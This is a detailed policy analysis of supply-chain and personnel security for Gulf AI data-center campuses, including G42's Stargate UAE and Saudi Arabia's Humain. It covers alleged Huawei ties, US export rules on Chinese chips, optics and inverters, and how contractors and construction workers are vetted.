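The most serious allegation is that G42 technology reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* says the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It adds that it was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use and that the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 rejected "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

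FDD calls the report unconfirmed, but still wanted the Trump administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The alleged transfer happened before G42 removed the Huawei equipment, so it does not show that G42 broke its later promises. Removing hardware isn't enough to prevent such transfers, because employees can still send software to China over American switches. Preventing them requires controls on what employees may share and with whom.

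In a July 2024 letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on foreign affairs and on China, requested an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China's government, Communist Party and military. They wanted a briefing before the Microsoft deal entered its second phase, which involved restricted chips and model weights, according to The Japan Times (2024). BIS reportedly approved chips for Microsoft's UAE site in late 2024. No such assessment is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials who approved the chips had seen one.

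In January 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for clear limits on business with companies tied to the party (*Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines*, 2025). Published limits would help G42 as well as its critics, because the company would know which remaining ties it had to cut.

The Emirati government says the choice is permanent. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Al Otaiba says on the UAE Embassy's website. A senior Microsoft executive told CSIS that it may soon be too technically difficult for the UAE to switch back to Huawei's AI systems. The CSIS researchers were sceptical because large AI companies have enough engineers to switch, and Core42 already designs its services to work with different kinds of chips.

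Emirati officials told CSIS they were willing to break with China in AI mainly because they believed American technology was better. If Chinese chips catch up, G42 will have less reason to avoid them. An operator that has removed Huawei's equipment should therefore keep the inventory up to date and check new purchases against it, especially when a new hall opens or a supplier changes.

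## Sourcing equipment for a new campus

Buyers for a new campus have no old Huawei switches to remove, but they have to decide which equipment counts as Chinese before they order anything. A ban could cover products from blacklisted companies such as Huawei, products from any company headquartered in China, products made in China, or products containing any Chinese part. An American switch with Chinese optics would be allowed under a ban on Chinese companies' products but not under a ban on Chinese parts. The buyers also need to know whether the ban applies only to the server hall, to the whole campus, or also to equipment outside it.

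The conditions that determine which equipment G42 and Humain can use are unpublished, and BIS's two public standards for foreign data centers differ on what they restrict. Before sending out tenders, buyers should therefore get the American partner's written definition of restricted equipment and of how far the restriction extends. Buyers who interpret the restriction too narrowly may have to remove equipment later, but interpreting it too broadly also costs money because some products, such as solar panels, have few suppliers outside China.

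### Humain's promise and G42's claim

In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for permission to buy American chips, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain three weeks later.

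As Amin described it, the promise is firm but covers only Humain's own purchases from Huawei. It does not mention other Chinese makers such as ZTE or Hikvision, and a cooling contractor could install a Huawei controller that Humain did not buy. The written guarantees may cover these gaps, but they are not public. An inspector should look for the same promise in Humain's contracts with its builders, landlords and maintenance firms.

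According to Semafor, G42 claims to use only hardware "made exclusively by Western nations", which is much broader than the promise. The table compares the promise and the claim with the American rules that apply to a Gulf buyer. A license condition or contract can add a ban in any row.

| Equipment | US rule | Humain's pledge | G42's reported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | BIS presumes that using Huawei's Ascend chips and similar Chinese ones is unlawful | Excludes Huawei's chips | Excludes all Chinese chips |
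| Servers | A Chinese-owned assembler needs a license to receive advanced chips | Excludes Huawei's servers, but not those of Lenovo, another Chinese maker | Excludes every server from a Chinese factory |
| Switches and optics | No general ban | Excludes Huawei's products | Doubtful for optics, which come mostly from Chinese companies |
| Cameras and building controls | No general ban | Excludes Huawei's products | Unclear whether it applies |
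| Power, cooling and batteries | No general ban | Excludes Huawei's products | Unclear whether it applies |
| Public telecom network | No general ban | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### AI chips

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List on May 16, 2019, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). The listing does not bar others from buying from Huawei, but BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) comes close to banning purchases of the company's AI chips.

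General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to buy, use, finance or service a controlled item if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. BIS argues that advanced Chinese chips are probably subject to the EAR even when a Chinese company designs them and a Chinese factory makes them, because the designers use American software or the factory uses machines based on American technology. The designer would have needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. If they had no such licenses, the chips are the product of a violation, and anyone who uses them knowing this violates General Prohibition 10.

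BIS names three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It extends the presumption to every chip above its performance threshold from a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Before using such a chip, a buyer should confirm with the supplier that BIS authorised both transfers, which Huawei is unlikely to be able to show. BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip only to analyse what it can do, for instance by taking it apart. Others risk fines, prison and loss of access to American exports. Law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, adds that the guidance covers foreign companies as well as American ones and that no license exception for advanced computing applies.

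When BIS announced the guidance on May 13, 2025, its press release said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. Within about a week, BIS had deleted the phrase but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The deletion changed little for a Gulf buyer because the guidance still has no geographical limit, though BIS now warns of a risk instead of calling every use a violation.

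China's Commerce Ministry responded that anyone who carries out the American measures, or helps to, may be breaking China's anti-foreign sanctions law. A Gulf company with business in China could therefore be punished by either side over the same order. Choosing Nvidia because its chips are faster should be safe under both laws, but a tender that excludes Ascend and cites the BIS guidance would give Beijing written evidence that the company was carrying out the American measures. Humain has already accepted some of this risk, because Amin said publicly that its pledge was a guarantee to American officials.

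The guidance has not stopped other governments from considering Huawei. Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's chips for a $494 million national AI project (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Huawei has also bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 Ascend chips, and the State Department responded by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, 2026). G42 and Humain have more to lose, since their campuses will depend on American chips for years. They also have American alternatives to Nvidia. CSIS found that G42 was the largest customer of the chip startup Cerebras and had a partnership with Qualcomm, while Humain runs systems with AMD processors.

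### Tracing one server rack

For a rack built around Nvidia's GB300, with 72 AI processors, the purchase order shows the brand, but most brands hire contract manufacturers, such as Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan, to build the rack. To identify the assembler, the buyer needs the factory's address, a certificate of origin and the legal name of the factory's owner. The corporate group's name is not enough, because Foxconn does much of its server business through a subsidiary headquartered in Shenzhen. The country of assembly is not enough either. Lenovo has announced a server plant in Riyadh, with another PIF company as its partner, so a rack made there could be both Saudi-made and Chinese-branded.

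Export law already rules out some assemblers. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies, which dates from November 2023, applies wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned factory in Malaysia therefore cannot lawfully receive Nvidia's processors without a license, and neither can a factory in China, whoever owns it. This pushes final assembly out of China, but ordinary circuit boards, fans, power supplies and cables can still come from there.

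The buyer asks for a bill of materials, which lists every component and its maker, but brands often treat it as a trade secret. An assembler may also approve several suppliers for the same part and switch between them from one batch to the next, so the buyer might learn that one of three companies made the power supply but not which one. A customer that orders thousands of racks has the leverage to demand the exact maker of any part that stores software or carries data, and notice before a supplier changes, though this isn't worth doing for parts like capacitors and screws.

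Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, is harder to trace than the physical parts. A rack contains dozens of firmware programs. The most sensitive one runs on the management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart a server or reinstall its software remotely. The buyer should ask who wrote this firmware and who can issue updates, then check the installed copy against the maker's digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the file after the maker signed it, but not which subcontractor wrote the code or whether it already had a hidden flaw when it was signed. Few makers will hand over the source code, so the buyer usually can't trace the firmware back any further than the signed file.

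G42's claim to all-Western hardware looks doubtful by this test. Taiwan and South Korea, which supplies much of the processors' memory, could loosely be counted as Western in a political sense. But only a full parts list could show that G42 had also avoided mainland China for every board, fan and power supply. The optical components are an even bigger problem.

### Optics and the American rules at home

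Optical transceivers are small modules at each end of a fiber link that convert electrical signals to light and back. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that Chinese companies supply nearly two thirds of the world's transceivers (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts China's market share at 56 percent. On either figure, Chinese transceivers are so common that a buyer who wants none has to avoid them deliberately.

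If each processor in the GB300 rack has its own fiber link to a switch, the rack needs 144 transceivers, counting both ends. At the Middle East Institute's rate, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would have about 100,000 processors and need some 200,000 transceivers, not counting those that connect the switches to one another.

An inspector can check the modules without opening every port, because most switches can report the maker and serial number stored in each one. A reseller can rewrite that data, so the inspector should also pull out and examine a random sample. If all 300 modules in a sample are non-Chinese, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the total are Chinese. This is a good test of a purchasing policy, but it would almost certainly miss a single module planted by a spy.

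The US government has been stricter about brands than about parts in its own market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and that new devices on the list cannot get it. Models authorised earlier can stay on sale.

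In July 2026 the FCC announced a plan to extend its Covered List to the parts inside a device as well as the finished product, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*. In early August, officials were drafting a ban on Chinese devices in American data centers, according to *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* (Stan, 2026). At the time, the FCC was also reportedly preparing to stop imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Counterpoint warned that cutting off Chinese optics would raise costs for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and leave their expensive processors idle more often. The rule the FCC adopted was narrower. It bars new devices that contain certain "logic-bearing" parts from companies on the Covered List, but does not cover Chinese transceivers, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and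 Cheng, 2026).

These rules do not bind a buyer in Abu Dhabi, since a switch that ships there from Taiwan never enters the American market. But they are a useful benchmark, because Washington would find it hard to justify banning all Chinese optics from an ordinary hall in Abu Dhabi while Microsoft can still use them in Virginia. A more workable condition would exclude the listed companies and require a serial-number record for every transceiver from other suppliers. Washington could reserve a complete ban for halls that hold unreleased models.

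The switches are easier to source. Humain's AMD systems went live in 2026 on a network built around Cisco's own chips, according to the three companies' announcement in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). If the announcement is accurate, this establishes the brand of the switches but not who made the optics plugged into them.

### Cameras and building controls

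Hikvision and Dahua, two of the Chinese companies covered by US limits on federal purchases, also make cameras that other firms sell under their own names. A buyer who wants to exclude them needs to know who made the hardware and firmware, and whether the camera contacts a server outside the site. The buyer needs the same information about door controllers and the computers that run the cooling. Contractors often choose this equipment late and buy it from a local distributor, so the main construction contract should name the excluded makers and bar every subcontractor from using equipment they made.

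The July 2026 rule for the UAE makes some American security equipment easier to get. BIS lets the eight listed US companies and their subsidiaries receive items such as thermal cameras under License Exception STA, without an individual license, "to enable data center buildouts". Thermal cameras detect people by their heat, so guards can use them to watch a long desert fence at night.

The STA exception may not work where an Emirati company guards the site, because the rule in the Federal Register does not approve G42 or Core42 for it. If Oracle imported thermal cameras for Stargate UAE and G42's guards watched the screens, BIS might treat G42 as an end user, and the shipment would then need a license or another exception. G42 could pay for the cameras as long as Oracle's own staff received and operated them, because the purchaser does not need approval. G42 could also ask BIS to add STA to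 its entry. Emirati government agencies already have full approval, so the armed forces could use such cameras to protect a campus. The exporter must still file the usual export declaration.

Saudi Arabia is not in Country Group A:5, so this route isn't open to Humain or its American partners there. The license requirement can backfire by leading a contractor in a hurry to buy a Chinese thermal camera, which needs no American paperwork. Site managers should apply for any license well before the fence is due.

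### Power, cooling and batteries

Huawei also makes solar inverters and power equipment for data centers, so Humain's pledge affects more than its computer network. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Many inverters connect to the internet so that the maker can monitor and update them, and anyone who controls enough of them could cut the power. Solar panels have no such connection, and Chinese factories make most of the world's panels and lithium-ion batteries, so a ban on all Chinese power equipment would cost a lot and add little security. It makes more sense to exclude Chinese inverters, battery controllers and any remote access by Chinese companies, but accept Chinese panels and battery cells.

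Shortly before the August reports on data-center devices, the US government also added new foreign-made inverters to the Covered List. Morrison Foerster points out that recent additions of this kind, as written, apply to every foreign country, although lawyers widely understand them to target China. BIS used the Covered List in its 2025 security standard, and a Gulf buyer might do the same in a contract by banning "anything on the Covered List". Read literally, that clause could now keep a German inverter out of a building in Riyadh. The contract should name the excluded companies, or at least specify which dated version of the list applies.

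A data center operator has less control over power plants outside the campus, because the utility chooses their equipment and may have done so before anyone planned the campus. The operator can still ask the utility who made the inverters and battery controllers, who can log in to them, and whether the plant could run with those outside connections closed. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the operator can install enough generators and batteries of its own to keep running through a sudden loss of supply. The backup power planned for the Emirati campus since the Iranian attacks would also help.

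In cooling equipment, the controller usually poses more of a security risk than the pump or chiller it runs. Buyers could accept a Chinese pump if an approved company supplied the controls and no outside engineer could access them without permission. A ban on everything of Chinese origin would rule out the pump regardless of its controls.

### The telecom network beyond the fence

Huawei has a strong position in the UAE's public networks. CSIS notes that Huawei and the state telecom company e& launched a cloud platform for 5G mobile networks in March 2022, months after e& launched a similar one with Microsoft. In an October 2025 statement published by Zawya, e& said it would add Huawei's AI features to its 5G core, the part of a mobile network that manages connections and directs traffic. The two companies then completed a trial of "network slicing", which divides one physical network into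 several virtual ones, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *e& and Huawei redefine 5G-Advanced with intelligent dynamic network slicing* (2026).

The other Emirati operator, du, also works with Huawei. Huawei's *du first global integration of 25Gbps E-band Backhaul into 5G-A* (2025) describes a three-year agreement that du signed in December 2025, after installing a fast Huawei microwave link at a mobile site. RCR Wireless' *Du targets 10Gbps 5G-A upgrade with Huawei* reports a further preliminary agreement to upgrade du's network for malls, airports and other places.

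These deals concern mobile networks, and a large data center sends most of its traffic over fiber, so they do not show that Huawei equipment handles the traffic of any G42 site. But e& provides connectivity for Khazna, and it signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with AWS in October 2024. CSIS found it unclear whether the UAE's promise to decouple from China in AI extended to 5G. Anyone assessing a site should ask e& who made each device between the building and the international cables.

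Saudi companies also keep buying from China. In June 2026 NHC Innovation, a Saudi provider of digital services, signed partnership agreements with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance at an event in Shenzhen, according to TradeArabia's *NHC Innovation inks strategic deals with Chinese majors* (2026). Humain's promise covers only Humain, so these agreements don't break it, but they could matter if Humain rents space from such a company or connects to its systems.

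Encryption removes much of the risk from outside networks. If the servers encrypt data before it leaves the building and the operator keeps the keys, a Huawei router along the way can copy the traffic but not read it. The router can still record how much data moves, when, and between which places, and whoever controls it can slow or cut the connection.

Encryption gives less protection inside the server hall. Processors usually have to decrypt data before working on it, and operators often leave traffic between processors unencrypted because encryption slows it down. Compromised firmware on a server could therefore read a model's weights unencrypted. Separating the computing network from the cameras and cooling would not help, because the firmware is already on the computing side. A strict limit on what can leave the hall would help by keeping a stolen copy of the weights from getting out.

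Even with separation, a compromised camera with its own route to the internet could show when guards change shift or what an engineer types on a keypad. Similarly, the operator of a 5G core can tell which phones are near a site and when. A foreign intelligence service with access to those records could look for engineers to recruit. Both e& and Huawei would have a lot to lose if caught sharing such data, and e& says its new features are opt-in and include privacy controls.

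Many data centers keep a mobile modem connected to the management controllers so that engineers can still log in if the fiber fails. This modem could bypass the main firewall and undermine many of the other precautions. In the UAE it would probably use the network of e& or du, and switching from e& to du would not necessarily avoid Huawei equipment. An inspector should find every such modem, check that its traffic is encrypted and ask who holds the passwords.

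## Vetting contractors and workers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

An operator has to check its builders as well as its equipment, because a crew that installs an approved American switch can also run an extra cable from it. Builders are harder to check than a switch with a permanent serial number, because a contractor can be sold halfway through a job and a workforce of thousands changes every week.

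### Who is building the sites

ALEC, a Dubai contractor, is building the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. It told the Dubai stock exchange that work was progressing, according to Zawya, and ALEC Holdings' *Integrated Annual Report 2025* lists the "Stargate Data Centre" as a new project. Khazna, the G42 company developing the campus, oversees the work. Neither the list of subcontractors nor the name of the next phase's contractor is public, although crews were already mobilising for that phase in December 2026.

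ALEC may need fewer outside firms than most builders. ALEC Holdings' *Company Overview* lists in-house businesses for fit-out, façades, technology and data centers, but it doesn't specify which of them work on the campus.

Khazna was also building three data centers for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 MW, when executives spoke to the CSIS researchers in late 2024. Khazna doesn't name the customers for its individual sites, but three fit the description. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* (2025) gives a combined 60 MW for two in Abu Dhabi, at Mafraq and Masdar City, and 100 MW for one in Ajman. MEED's *Khazna expects to build more 100MW-scale data centres* (2024) describes the Ajman project and reports that Laing O'Rourke, a British contractor, had started building for Khazna by October 2024. If these are the Microsoft sites, Laing O'Rourke built the largest of the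 three.

Humain's best-known builder is Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology company. MIS won a contract to design and build an AI data center in December 2025. Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain awards AI data center project to MIS* (2025) gives an estimated contract value of nearly 1.9 billion riyals. By August 2026, the project had grown from 50 MW to 250 MW and the contract to 8.76 billion riyals ($2.34 billion), according to *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026).

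Humain has hired Hatch of Canada, Egis of France and the American firm JLL as advisers for its 6 GW campus in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) describes a tender for substations, roads, drains and underground fiber networks on a site of 24 square kilometres. Companies had to submit design proposals with their bids, so even losing bidders may have seen where the fiber will run. Humain should have screened the companies before it sent out the documents.

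| Project | Developer | Known builders and advisers | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Khazna | ALEC | Subcontractors |
| Ajman, 100 MW | Khazna | Laing O'Rourke | Subcontractors; the customer |
| Humain AI data center, 250 MW | Humain | MIS | Subcontractors |
| Humain campus, Riyadh, 6 GW | Humain | Hatch, Egis and JLL | The winner of the infrastructure contract |
| Oxagon, first 100 MW | Humain and DataVolt | None named | The main contractor |
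| AirTrunk–Humain site, 250 MW | AirTrunk, an Australian developer, and Humain | None named | Bidders and winner |

MEED's *Firms prepare bids for 250MW Airtrunk data centre* (2026) reported in April that contractors were preparing bids for the site in the last row. That site has the same capacity as the expanded MIS project, so the two rows may describe the same site.

### Chinese builders around the campuses

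No Chinese company appears among the known builders of the Abu Dhabi campus or Humain's sites, which is unusual for large projects in the region. In 2024, Chinese contractors won $90 billion of work in the Middle East and North Africa, 26 percent of the total, and nearly 30 percent of the work in Saudi Arabia, according to MEED's *Chinese firms dominate region's projects market* (2025). China State Construction Engineering Corporation, which the Chinese government owns, now has more work under way in the Gulf than any other contractor. It ranks second in the UAE, with $5.6 billion of work, mostly in real estate and roads, according to MEED's *Construction guard undergoes a shift* (2026).

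Excluding Chinese contractors costs money. They have lower labor and material costs, backing from state banks and enough staff to put large teams on a site quickly. In 2024 the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, encouraged agreements worth up to $50 billion with Chinese banks to finance Chinese firms working in Saudi Arabia. Humain has promised Washington not to buy from Huawei, but that promise doesn't prevent it from using Chinese construction companies.

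Chinese state companies are much more visible in the power supply. China Energy Engineering (Energy China) is building Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW gas plant outside Abu Dhabi, under a $1.7 billion contract. The work includes design, equipment, staff training and maintenance during the warranty period, so the company's engineers will have access after the plant opens (Yicai, *China's CEEC Rises After Signing USD1.7 Billion EPC Deal*, 2026). PowerChina and India's Larsen & Toubro are building a solar and battery project in Abu Dhabi that will deliver 1 GW around the clock, partly for data centers, MEED reports. In Saudi Arabia, PowerChina and Energy China signed contracts for 7 GW of solar and wind power (Carrie Xiao, *PowerChina and Energy China sign Saudi PV and wind contracts totalling 7GW*).

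None of these reports links a plant to a particular AI campus, but power stations feed a shared grid, so the campuses will probably use some of these plants' electricity. A builder with lasting access to a power station could help cause a blackout, but that access would not help it reach the processors. Backup generators are a better response to this risk than demanding that Abu Dhabi stop hiring Chinese power companies.

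Some Chinese work is closer to sensitive sites. According to MEED's *China State wins Abu Dhabi photovoltaic project* (2025), China State won a contract for a solar plant at Tawazun Industrial Park in Abu Dhabi, where several arms makers have factories. The contract includes two years of operation and maintenance. Chinese companies also invest directly in Saudi data centers outside the Humain projects. MEED's *GCC’s top five data centre projects* describes a $1.9 billion joint venture with China Mobile International and a Shanghai company. The venture planned sites in Dammam and Neom, the development that includes Oxagon. A contractor could easily work for both that venture and Humain.

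The best-known warning about Chinese builders is a 2018 Le Monde report that computers in the African Union headquarters, which China State Construction built in Addis Ababa, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it. If the report was right, the problem was in the computer network, and hiring a different company to pour the foundations would not have prevented it. For a Gulf campus, this suggests strict rules for contractors that install cables, locks and controls, and looser rules for those that do earthworks and roads.

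### Checking a contractor

The operator has to know which company is signing. ALEC is a group with a holding company, a construction business, an energy business and several smaller units, and a clean report on one doesn't cover the others. The contract should give the license number, the office that issued it and the registered name in Arabic, because English spellings vary too much to search reliably. The family behind MIS, for example, can appear as Moammar, Muammar or Mu'ammar.

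Finding the right company register in the UAE takes some work because each emirate licenses companies on its mainland, while more than 40 free zones license their own. The free zones have their own company rules and often allow full foreign ownership. Anyone can use a national online register to confirm that many of these companies exist and see what business they are in. Saudi Arabia is simpler because the Ministry of Commerce runs one commercial register for most companies.

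Officials in the UAE and Saudi Arabia can read private companies' filings on who ultimately owns them, but the filings are confidential, so an American partner or a journalist can't. Since 2020, most UAE companies have had to tell their registrar which people own or control at least 25 percent of them. The country's two financial free zones, one of which is in Abu Dhabi, have similar rules of their own. Saudi Arabia introduced a 25 percent threshold for its ownership filings in April 2025.

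Stock exchange listings reveal more about ownership. ALEC floated in 2025, and its listing shows that its parent is the Investment Corporation of Dubai, the emirate's sovereign wealth fund. MIS is listed in Riyadh, and El Chmouri and Sazonov report that two brothers, Ibrahim and Khalid Al Moammar, own just over half of it. DataVolt is private, but MEED identifies its sole owner as Vision Invest, a Saudi developer. Tracing DataVolt's ownership further would require finding out who owns Vision Invest.

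An operator can go beyond public sources by refusing to hire any company that won't provide a certified copy of its ownership filing. It can also ask for the same document for each shareholder up the chain. If the chain ends in a nominee or an offshore fund that won't name its investors, the operator should find another contractor. The 25 percent threshold leaves a gap, because five Chinese investors with 20 percent each could own a whole company without any of them having to appear in the filing. Asking for every owner above 5 percent closes most of this gap.

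A contractor's owner can also change. According to MEED, Laing O'Rourke was looking for a buyer for its Middle East business in November 2026. The buyer would presumably acquire the drawings of every data center the business has built, along with any duty to return and fix defects. Khazna should have a right to approve the buyer, or at least to get the drawings back. If its contracts contain no such right, it should negotiate one before the sale closes.

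**Sanctions and the Entity List.** The US government's Consolidated Screening List combines the Entity List with Treasury's sanctions lists and several others, and anyone can search it for free. The search can match misspelled names but can miss a company that has changed its name, so the screener should also search for the company's addresses, directors and owners.

Subsidiaries of listed companies are harder to screen. For years the Entity List covered only the companies named on it, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary unless the exporter knew it was a front. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, after a trade truce with China, and set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026. Unless BIS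 has extended the suspension, the rule applies again, and an exporter should confirm this in the current regulations. An operator choosing a contractor should treat a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed company as listed whether or not the rule is in force.

Even when in force, the Affiliates Rule would not cover some companies that an inspector would worry about. In 2020, BIS put several subsidiaries of China Communications Construction on the Entity List for helping build artificial islands in the South China Sea. China Harbour, another subsidiary, ranks third among contractors in the Gulf. The rule extends from a listed company to the companies it owns, so it would not cover China Harbour just because its sister companies are listed.

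The Pentagon also publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", which in 2022 included some of China's largest contractors. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. A Gulf developer can hire a listed company without breaking the EAR, unless a license condition or contract forbids it.

**Other clients.** Most good contractors in the region have worked with Chinese companies, so excluding them would leave few bidders. MIS's clients include Saudi ministries, Aramco and the telecom company STC, according to El Chmouri and Sazonov. The operator should ask who else will see its drawings. If a contractor stores plans for a Humain hall on a server it shares with a Chinese joint-venture partner, the partner may be able to read them. A separate project team with its own storage would prevent this at modest cost.

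**Subcontractors.** The expanded Humain contract is worth about seven times MIS's 2025 revenue, so MIS will almost certainly subcontract much of the work. Those subcontractors may hire smaller firms, and the company that terminates the fiber can be four contracts away from Humain. Humain should have the right, under its contract with MIS, to approve every firm that works on cables, access control or server halls, however far down the chain. Firms that only dig or paint need less scrutiny, provided they finish before the sensitive equipment arrives.

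Public reports are a poor substitute for a supplier list from the contractor. For example, Masdar, the state company developing the Abu Dhabi solar project, chose the Chinese manufacturer CATL as preferred battery supplier (Masdar, 2025), and MEED still listed CATL as the supplier at financial close. But *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS*, published by Energy-Storage.news, names BYD and Sungrow, which are also Chinese. Masdar may have changed or added suppliers after its announcement. Anyone relying on press reports to vet a data center could similarly misidentify the firm that installed its locks.

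### Checking a worker

The Abu Dhabi site had 3,500 workers in October 2025, according to The Circuit's *UAE's Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S.* The National (2025) reported more than 5,000 by early December. At least 1,500 new people therefore gained access to the site in about two months, or about 25 a day, not counting replacements for those who left. There is no comparable public figure for Humain's sites.

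Most construction workers in the Gulf come from South Asia. Recruiters in cities such as Kathmandu and Dhaka find them, often for labor suppliers that employ them in the Gulf and hire them out to subcontractors. The main contractor may know only a worker's name, from a list the supplier sent the night before. To vet the worker, the data center operator needs the supplier's file, including a passport copy, a full employment history and the recruiter's name.

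Recruitment fees are a security risk as well as an injustice. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both prohibit employers from passing these fees on to workers, but recruiters in the workers' home countries often charge them anyway. A worker who owes a year's wages is easier to bribe, and a foreign intelligence service could easily pay off his debt. Refunding the fees of the few hundred people who will work near the network would cost far less than one rack of processors.

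The file should also contain a police certificate from the worker's home country. The operator has to ask for it because a work visa doesn't prove that anyone has checked the worker's criminal record. In February 2018 the UAE made certificates a general requirement for work visas, then suspended the rule within two months. Saudi Arabia stopped requiring them from Indians in November 2022.

Police certificates are useful, but each lists convictions in only one country and under one name, so a worker who has spent eight years in Qatar needs one from there too. Some certificates are forged, so the operator should check a sample with the police forces named on them. Even a genuine certificate will rarely expose a spy, because intelligence services don't usually recruit people with criminal records for this kind of job.

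### Host-state security passes

The UAE and Saudi governments can check much more about a worker than an employer can. They hold immigration records, fingerprints and police files, and their intelligence services may know whom the worker has been calling.

In Abu Dhabi, the Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority (CICPA), a military body, guards sites such as oil fields and ports, and workers need a CICPA pass to enter. The employer applies with the worker's documents, and CICPA decides. The AI campus's cost and closeness to an air base suggest that the government treats it as critical infrastructure. If so, workers there probably need a similar pass.

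In Saudi Arabia, the High Commission for Industrial Security, which answers to the Interior Ministry, sets rules for fences, gates and access control at oil, power and industrial plants. Applying them to an AI campus would give a builder a tested local standard. But their designers mainly had sabotage and terrorism in mind, and a fence doesn't stop an authorised electrician from bringing in a memory stick.

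A state pass gets a worker through the outer gate, but the operator has to decide which buildings the worker may enter and for how long. Badges should carry a photograph, work with a fingerprint reader and expire when the job ends. Otherwise a foreman who is short a worker could give a spare badge to someone who hasn't been vetted. Operators should ban phones in sensitive buildings and, while the war with Iran continues, near the perimeter, because photographs of generators and air defenses would help an attacker aim a missile.

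Turnover gradually replaces vetted workers with new ones who need checks. If 30 percent of 5,000 workers leave each year, which would not be unusual in construction, the site needs 1,500 replacements, or about 30 a week. Contractors will be tempted to let new arrivals start before their checks are complete. Reuters reported a planned move from one campus to a network of sites, which would add gates and transfers between sites. An inspector can test the system by comparing one week's payroll with the gate log and following up on anyone who appears in only one of them.

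### Depending on a state that owns the developer

American officials can check a worker's name against their own databases, but they can't search Emirati police files or question the worker's neighbours in Nepal. They also can't give the workforce security clearances, which are generally open only to US citizens. For most of the 5,000 workers, the US side has to accept the host government's assessment.

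Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar point to The Cipher Brief about screening the customers of Gulf data centers. She said that once the United States hands such checks to another country, it becomes much harder to ensure they are done correctly. The problem is worse with workers, because an American cloud company can at least ask its customers for documents directly.

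The host state also has an interest in the outcome of vetting. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and the Saudi crown prince, who is also prime minister, chairs Humain. If a security officer had doubts about a subcontractor whose 300 electricians were needed on Monday, refusing them would delay a project that belongs to his own superiors. Builders in the UAE were also under deadline pressure. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executive of G42's shareholder Mubadala, had publicly promised the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026, and Khazna finished the buildings in December.

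State ownership also has advantages for vetting. A private developer couldn't get intelligence checks on workers such as plumbers, and both governments have reason to vet carefully because they would lose their supply of chips if a scandal broke. They have even stronger reasons to look for Iranian agents, because Iran has already attacked data centers in the UAE.

US and Emirati interests are less closely aligned on China. The UAE wants to keep Chinese trade and investment, and one of its strategists told CSIS researchers that a complete break with China was "anathema" to Emirati policymakers. A vetting officer in Abu Dhabi might take a link to a Chinese company less seriously than an American officer would. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has much reason to report a worker who is spying for its own intelligence service, and Washington cannot check for such workers through the government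 they spy for.

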